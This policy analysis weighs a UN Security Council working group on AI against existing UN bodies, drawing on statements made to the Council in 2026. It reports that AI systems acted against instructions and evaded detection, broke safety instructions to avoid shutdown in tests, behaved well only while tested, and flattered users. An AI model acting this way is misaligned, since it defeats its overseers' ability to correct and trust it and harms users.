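**Yoshua Bengio**, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. He named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

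**Sam Altman**, the head of OpenAI, said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He wanted common standards for measuring what AI can do and how dangerous it is, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other of new vulnerabilities.

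**Dario Amodei**, the head of Anthropic, asked for narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a way for governments to assess advanced models and verify each other's commitments. His third request was for common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a duty to notify others of incidents that matter for global security.

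**Clément Delangue**, who runs Hugging Face, said the attack on his company showed the need for more openness. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, records of each step an AI agent took. He stressed the danger of unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. He said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. He also warned against science-fiction imagery, which he thought frightened the public and should not drive decisions.

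All four speakers wanted better incident reporting, so it is the most obvious subject for a working group. But they disagreed on who should see the reports. Altman proposed secure channels, which would keep a newly found weakness among people who can repair it. Delangue proposed shared traces, which would let outside researchers check a company's account of an incident, but a full trace would also show criminals how the break-in worked. A working group could agree on a compromise, such as a short public notice immediately and the full trace after the repairs.

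Amodei's proposal on biological weapons would add less new law than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means. The tests would be the useful part, because they could show, before a company releases a model, whether it helps people make a pathogen. The convention has no inspectors who could do that.

None of the four is reported to have asked for a Council working group. They asked for standards and reporting systems but did not specify which body should run them.

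### How the permanent members answered

| Member | Position on a UN role in 2026 | What it suggests about a working group |
|---|---|---|
| France | Countries should write rules together within the UN and set up global governance of AI | The likeliest sponsor |
| United Kingdom | Governments should work towards one set of global principles and standards | Probably in favour, but busy with the G20 |
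| China | The UN should be the main channel for governing technology | In favour of a UN role, perhaps in a body open to all states |
| Russia | Each state sets its own controls, and any dialogue is between governments and by consensus | Would probably insist on a veto and keep companies out |
| United States | No new global governance structures; forums should share good practice | Against, unless the group only exchanged information |

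Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, he said AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He also compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when governments had to regulate a new technology to get its benefits and avoid the worst.

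Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, began with the AI companies' own warnings, telling the Council that the technology's founders were right to say that nobody should leave the prevention of disaster to them. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that he wanted more rigorous testing, government access to what companies are doing, and stronger defences against what testing misses. He announced that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The United States could still block agreement there, because all five permanent members of the Council belong to the G20, which also works by consensus.

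China and the United States disagreed most openly. Fu attacked "certain major Powers" that try to keep their technological lead through monopoly, and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries, as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. In November Fu added that governments should not define national security too broadly, according to El Balad's Egyptian report *الصين*. He was presumably criticizing American limits on technology exports, but a government could also use his argument against a Security Council body on AI.

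Speaking for the United States, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said that dialogue in the Council and elsewhere "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (Anews, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026).

The American objection applies to any UN body that would govern AI. Most of the other objections concern the Security Council in particular, so a government could hold them and still support a General Assembly working group.

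### Whether AI is the Council's business

At the July 2023 meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI. He said the subject needed a professional, scientific discussion that could take several years, and that specialised forums were already holding it. Zeng wanted much the same kind of discussion, but the two differed over where it should take place.

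Brazil made a more careful version of this argument. Its ambassador told the UN Security Council that companies had developed AI mostly for civilian use and that its largest effects would probably be peaceful, so it was premature to view it mainly as a security problem. He asked members not to "overly securitize" AI by concentrating the discussion in the Council, and said the General Assembly was the best place for long-term work. But he wanted the Council to stay ready to respond to incidents. Switzerland, then a Council member, thought the Council should actively follow developments and take guidance on the law from the Assembly.

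Supporters of a Council role reply that whether AI is a security matter depends on its effects, not its origin. France argued in 2026 that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise usable for peace or war. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that Amodei told members the risks were serious enough to concern the Council and not only ministries of economy or technology. In 2023, the United States pointed out that the Council already deals with technologies with both civilian and military uses.

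The reply works for AI in NC3 and for a cyberattack that one state might blame on another, which are clearly matters of peace and security, but not for copyright, jobs or school essays. The Australian case lies in between, because a company's agent entered another country's government systems but nobody treated it as a threat to peace. If the same agent had entered a military network in Pakistan during a crisis with India, the Council would have had good reason to meet. A mandate could cover only AI that could cause or worsen a conflict between states.

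Russia seems to have moved from rejecting the subject to arguing about the terms. In September 2026, according to Shang and Tan, its deputy ambassador told the Council that human control over AI was the first priority in reducing the risks, and that each state should decide what the controls are. That autumn a committee of the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the resolution explicitly excludes military uses. Russia evidently accepts UN texts on civilian AI but objects to other states discussing military AI.

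### Innovation and national control

Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised not to hold back the growth of a technology that could be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and made light of warnings that AI could "kill us all". According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he also said the government would watch the technology and could use existing law enforcement powers.

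Kratsios gave his reasons the next day, arguing that governments cannot govern a technology they don't understand. He said they should first build their own expertise, that international bodies should help by spreading good practice, and that elected representatives should make the rules for their own people. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* had quoted him in February as similarly warning against bureaucracy and centralised control.

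Accountability is a serious objection, because American voters can't replace a UN committee that regulates AI badly, as they can Congress. A mistake in a single global rule would also affect every country at once, whereas separate national rules let governments compare results.

A working group could not impose rules on anyone, though, and under the Council's usual consensus rule the United States could block any wording it disliked. Comparing national testing methods, which Kratsios himself recommends, would be a reasonable first task. National control also has a gap. Australia can't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, whatever laws it passes, and its public learned about the June intrusion three months after it happened.

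"Drift," to use Kratsios's word, is a more realistic worry than a global regulator. If the group published a suggested threshold for reporting incidents, other countries could write it into their laws and require American companies to meet it before selling there. The United States would then face a standard it had never accepted, and its veto would not help. It could reduce this risk by taking part in the group and shaping the threshold.

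American policy has also changed with the administration. The Biden administration organised the Council's meeting in December 2024. In the British statement to that meeting, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership and credited it with the first General Assembly resolution on AI. Even the Trump administration accepts some international arrangements, since it has agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents, but it prefers them to be outside the UN and with a government that has something to offer in return.

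### The countries without a seat

A working group of the Council would have at most 15 members, leaving out at least 178 of the UN's 193. Brazil raised this in 2023 when it praised the Assembly's "universal composition". Guterres said more broadly, at the same February event as Kratsios, that a handful of countries must not decide AI's future. Interest in AI extends far beyond the Council. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

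The Council can invite other states to speak, as it did in September 2025, when there were so many speakers that members had to suspend the meeting and resume it later. A working group could invite them too, but they would have no part in its decisions and couldn't stop a text that affects them.

One advantage of a small body is that its members are more likely to agree unanimously on a text. If each government has an independent 1 per cent chance of rejecting a sentence, as in the earlier NPT example, all 15 Council members will accept it about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the treaty's 191 parties. In practice the advantage is smaller, because the permanent members are among the governments most likely to object to a sentence about their own forces.

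It makes sense for the General Assembly and the Security Council to divide the work. The Assembly has a much better claim to write standards that every country will have to follow, including countries that only use AI made elsewhere. A Council working group would be easier to justify if it dealt with its own members' military forces and with crises between states.

### Permanent members judging themselves

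All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, and the United States and China are home to the leading AI companies. A working group would therefore ask those governments to examine their own arsenals and industries. The Stimson Center noted the irony in the 2025 debate that a Council whose permanent membership still reflects 1945 must now deal with AI. Fu's attack on monopolies was a similar complaint, although China also has powerful AI companies.

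The companies also have a commercial interest in what they recommend. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pass the common tests their leaders proposed, but they can afford compliance more easily than a small rival can. Jack Clark of Anthropic warned the Council in 2023 that without reliable independent testing, governments risked regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to govern them. Delangue's call for open-source tools would benefit Hugging Face, which distributes them. These interests don't make the companies' advice wrong, but a working group should also hear from people without a commercial stake.

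The reply is that only the states that own a weapon can agree to handle it differently. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their own missiles, and those talks achieved more than many appeals from states that had none. A group that includes the weapon's owners is therefore more likely to change their behaviour, though it is less likely to say anything that would embarrass them.

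An elected member could chair the group, and independent scientists could supply the facts. These measures would make it harder for a permanent member to hide a weak argument, but they would not force that member to give up a system it wanted to keep.

### A divided Council

In 2026, the permanent members could not agree on whether the world needs common rules for AI. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (March 2026) asks more broadly whether the Council is "wired for purpose". The Stimson Center doubted that diplomacy designed in the age of telegrams could keep up with algorithms. The talks over the terrorism statement were also difficult, because members argued over the technology wording even though all 15 oppose terrorism.

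The members were less divided on particular subjects than on governance in general. China asked for emergency response, Britain for stronger defences and Russia for human control over AI's functions. The United States was about to agree with China on an incident channel. In 2024, all 15 members approved a general statement on science, even during the war in Ukraine.

That is enough for a group on incident reporting, but probably not for one expected to agree on NC3. A government can support a principle in a speech and still reject a text that others could cite against it. Russia told the Council in 2026 that humans must control AI, but four months earlier it had a sentence on human control removed from the NPT conference's draft final document.

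### Talk without results

A sceptic could accept every reply so far and still expect the group to produce only meetings. The record since 2023 partly supports this. In July 2023 the Chinese ambassador called AI a double-edged sword, and the Swiss representative used the same phrase about disinformation. Two years later the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* summed up the open debate by reporting that speakers had called AI a "double-edged sword".

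Some of the repetition comes from the format. A foreign minister reads a prepared statement for a few minutes and leaves, and nobody has to respond to the previous speaker. In a working group, the same diplomats would meet repeatedly to discuss a draft and would have to say which words they couldn't accept. They might still fail to agree, but the process would at least show where they disagree.

Discussion can also do harm when it replaces action. Altman and Amodei told the Council that their companies would slow down if they saw a danger, yet both companies had released new models within about a week of their calls for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A government that wanted to avoid regulating such companies could cite a UN working group as proof that somebody was dealing with the problem.

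The Council could guard against this by giving the group one modest task with a deadline, such as defining a serious AI incident within a year, and letting the mandate lapse if the group failed. All four speakers in 2026 had asked for better incident reporting, and the definition would not require any state to reveal how its weapons work. If the 15 members could not agree even on that, they would have little reason to go on to discuss nuclear command.

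## Other UN bodies that deal with AI

When Yi Zeng suggested his working group, no UN body focused mainly on AI. Since then, the General Assembly has created a scientific panel and an annual conference on civilian AI and has convened talks on military AI. A treaty group in Geneva has also kept working on autonomous weapons. These bodies now do most of the scientific work that Zeng wanted, but they do very little work on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and none of them could respond to an emergency.

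### The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities and risks without recommending policies. They can also publish shorter briefs on subjects they choose.

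This panel is close to the expert group Zeng described, and it draws on more countries than a Council group could. Ten of its 40 members come from eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea. Zeng is not a member.

The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and a full report is due in 2027. The preliminary findings cover both dangers that Zeng wanted his group to study, one of which was AI that exploits human weaknesses. The panel cites research in which additional training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive and false claims were as persuasive as true ones. It also links chatbots that flatter users and confirm their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. These harms are serious but fall far short of the human extinction that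 Zeng feared.

The other danger he named was superintelligence that people cannot control. The panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests, which can allow them to behave well only until the test is over. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The summary of the findings does not estimate how likely a loss of control is.

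The panel is also new evidence for Zeng's claim that experts agree more easily than politicians. Within a year of its creation, scientists from the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel put their names to a text on loss of control. The agreement was broad but not complete, since no member had to endorse every point. Agreement was probably easier because members took no instructions from governments and did not have to recommend anything. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because these would politicise the evidence. A working group that had to advise the Council on what to do would lose that advantage.

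The panel's finding about human review of civilian AI applies directly to nuclear launches. The panel warns that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not necessarily improve the outcome. It favours assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, depend heavily on context, require ethical judgement or cannot yet be verified automatically. Deciding whether a missile warning is genuine and how to respond meets all of these criteria. The finding therefore supports giving humans final authority, provided they are also involved before the final approval.

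The panel did not apply this finding to nuclear weapons because its founding resolution limits its activities to "the non-military domain". The limit appears in the preamble rather than the numbered paragraphs, but the panel treats it as binding. It also left out military AI, autonomous weapons, and military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology.

The boundary between civilian and military AI is hard to draw in practice. The panel describes how a model made by Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The panel could report this as a civilian matter, although a model that finds such flaws is as useful to a military cyber unit as to a bank.

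### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI. It is also limited to non-military subjects. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs wrote the summary of the meeting themselves, so it records the discussion without committing any government.

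Participants had sent over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack the computing power, skills and institutions to develop and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, because most of them have no advanced AI industry to make safe but are worried about falling behind. It also means that discussion of loss of control will have to share time with other priorities in a meeting that lasts two days a year.

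The United States took part in the Dialogue at working level, and a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. At a forum later that month, several participants were fairly positive about the Dialogue, though others thought the discussion had stayed abstract.

The resolution provides for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that meeting will consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The Assembly can then decide the future of both the Dialogue and the panel during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. That review is the obvious time to reconsider the military exclusion.

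### The Russian resolution of November 2026

Governments were arguing about the two bodies before that review. On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve the Russian draft resolution mentioned earlier, which supports the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, China and India voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

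The text opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and asks for wider access for developing countries, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay important decisions and said the disagreement was sharpest over technology sharing and development assistance. The Russian news reports of the vote quote him but none of his opponents, so his account of their motives needs some caution.

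The subject alone doesn't explain the division. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that also asked for better access to AI for developing countries, and 140 states supported it, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Some governments may have rejected the Russian text because of Russia's very poor relations with the West since it invaded Ukraine. Others may have rejected it because of its requirements on technology.

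Leaving out military uses did not produce agreement either. The Russian text won 58 per cent of the votes, excluding abstentions, while the Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI won 97 per cent. The 2025 resolution was less demanding, since it mainly arranged a meeting. Still, the Russian text's result is evidence against the idea that civilian AI is an uncontroversial subject on which governments can learn to cooperate before they turn to weapons.

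### Resolution 80/58 and the Geneva exchange

The Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution on military AI, number 80/58, on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations. Four nuclear-armed states opposed it and none abstained, a much better result than for resolution 80/23 the same day, when no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

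The United States objected because it opposed UN control over AI. Russia has objected to any new limits, and its ambassador to the UN has said that it sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI. The resolution only invited states to Geneva to discuss a report by the Secretary-General, existing proposals for norms and possible next steps. It gave the UN no control over AI and restricted nothing, so neither objection fits it closely. Both governments may have been thinking about what such talks could lead to.

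The informal exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first UN gathering on the subject and reports that the United States did not attend. Experts explained how armed forces use AI, for instance in the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces find targets in Iran. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and lead to unintended escalation.

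Most of the discussion was about conventional operations. Some participants warned about AI in nuclear command, and many stressed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The exchange was one of the few UN meetings where diplomats and researchers discussed final human authority over nuclear use alongside other military uses of AI.

Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months preparing options for the Assembly's autumn session.

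The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation, thinks the exchange could grow into a single, permanent forum on military AI. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) also warns that this will be difficult because there are so many separate initiatives and the great powers are reluctant to develop norms together. The absence of the United States supports that warning. A forum could draw up useful definitions without the United States, but the largest military user of AI would not be there to explain how it applies them.

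The military talks are limited in the opposite way to the panel. Resolution 79/239 of 2024, which preceded 80/58, does not cover civilian AI, according to the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. This division works for a targeting program or a medical chatbot, but it works badly if a criminal steals a company's general-purpose AI agent and an air-defence network then detects the agent as an intruder. The panel could study the agent and the military forum could discuss the network, but neither body's mandate covers the whole incident.

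### The expert group on autonomous weapons

The oldest of these efforts takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The group meets in Geneva and works by consensus.

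By November 2026 the group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The treaty's review conference was supposed to decide the next step. Brazil, Mexico, Austria and four other countries asked the conference to open negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

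The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome, pointing out that 163 states had backed negotiations in the First Committee a month earlier.

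The experts again made more progress than their governments. They described what rules might contain but left the legal question open, and the conference could not settle it either. The failure to settle it after ten years is a discouraging example for a Council group that would also work by consensus on military AI.

An automatic nuclear launch system would fit the description of an autonomous weapon almost exactly, since it would identify an attack and fire without anyone approving the strike. But the group cannot regulate such a system because the convention covers only conventional weapons. The group could still help indirectly if it adopts a definition of human control by 2028. Russia would then have accepted the definition along with everyone else and could no longer argue that none exists, and other governments could propose it for nuclear command.

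### What the existing bodies leave out

| Body or process | Civilian risks | Military AI | AI in NC3 | Loss of control | Emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Yes, in annual reports and briefs | Excluded | Excluded | Yes, for civilian systems | No |
| Global Dialogue | Yes, in an annual discussion | Excluded | Excluded | Possible under safe AI | No |
| Talks under resolution 80/58 | No | Yes, without binding results | Raised by some participants | Only as part of military AI | No |
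| Autonomous weapons group | No | Only conventional weapons that select and attack targets | No | Only in such weapons | No |
| Resolution 80/23 | No | No | Yes, through a demand and a debate in the Assembly | Only in nuclear command | No |

The UN covers NC3 less well than the table suggests. Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the agenda of one annual session, and the Geneva participants raised it during a meeting on another subject. No UN body is assigned to work on it between sessions.

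Emergency response is the clearest gap. The panel notes that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents, and that the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious ones. These measures help people learn from an incident afterwards, but they do not give a government anyone to call while an AI agent is still inside its network.

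### A Council group or a wider mandate

The simplest way to bring nuclear command into the UN's scientific work would be to remove the panel's military exclusion in the 2027 review. The panel already has members, a secretariat and a first set of findings, and no state has a veto in the Assembly. But the exclusion probably helped resolution 79/325 pass without a vote. Three months later, four nuclear-armed states voted against a resolution that only arranged talks on military AI. If the Assembly removed the exclusion over their objections, they might also stop cooperating with the panel on civilian risks.

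A wider mandate would also add less than it seems, because the panel summarises published research and governments publish very little about NC3. The panel could do much of the useful work under its present rules. It could write briefs on how well people supervise automated systems under time pressure, using evidence from aviation, hospitals and power grids, or on how AI performs in rare events missing from its training data. Defence ministries could draw their own conclusions, and no government would have to accept a discussion of its nuclear forces.

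For definitions and exchanges between militaries, the talks under resolution 80/58 are a better starting point than a new Council group. They are open to all states, so India, Israel and North Korea could take part without a Council seat, and 167 governments voted to hold them. The Assembly could explicitly add nuclear command to the agenda. The main weakness of the talks is that the United States can stay away, as it did in June. It would normally be a member of a Council group and could not avoid that so easily, but it could block the group's conclusions. The autonomous weapons group is poorly suited to a wider mandate because its treaty excludes nuclear weapons and it already has two years of difficult work ahead.

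The case for a Council group is strongest in emergencies. The UN Charter requires the Council to be able to function continuously, so each Council member must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, while the Dialogue meets for two days a year and the panel reports annually. The Council also does not have to decide whether an AI system is civilian or military before discussing it, because its responsibility depends on the threat to peace. It could deal with the stolen agent in the air-defence network as a single incident.

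That advantage has limits too. Diplomats in New York cannot shut down a data centre, and a permanent member whose company or military caused the incident could block a Council decision on it. The planned channel between the United States and China would be faster for an incident involving only those two countries, but it would not help if an American AI agent entered a Pakistani military network and Pakistan suspected India. A Council group could prepare for such a case by agreeing on contact points and the contents of the first message, and it could get the technical facts from the scientific panel.
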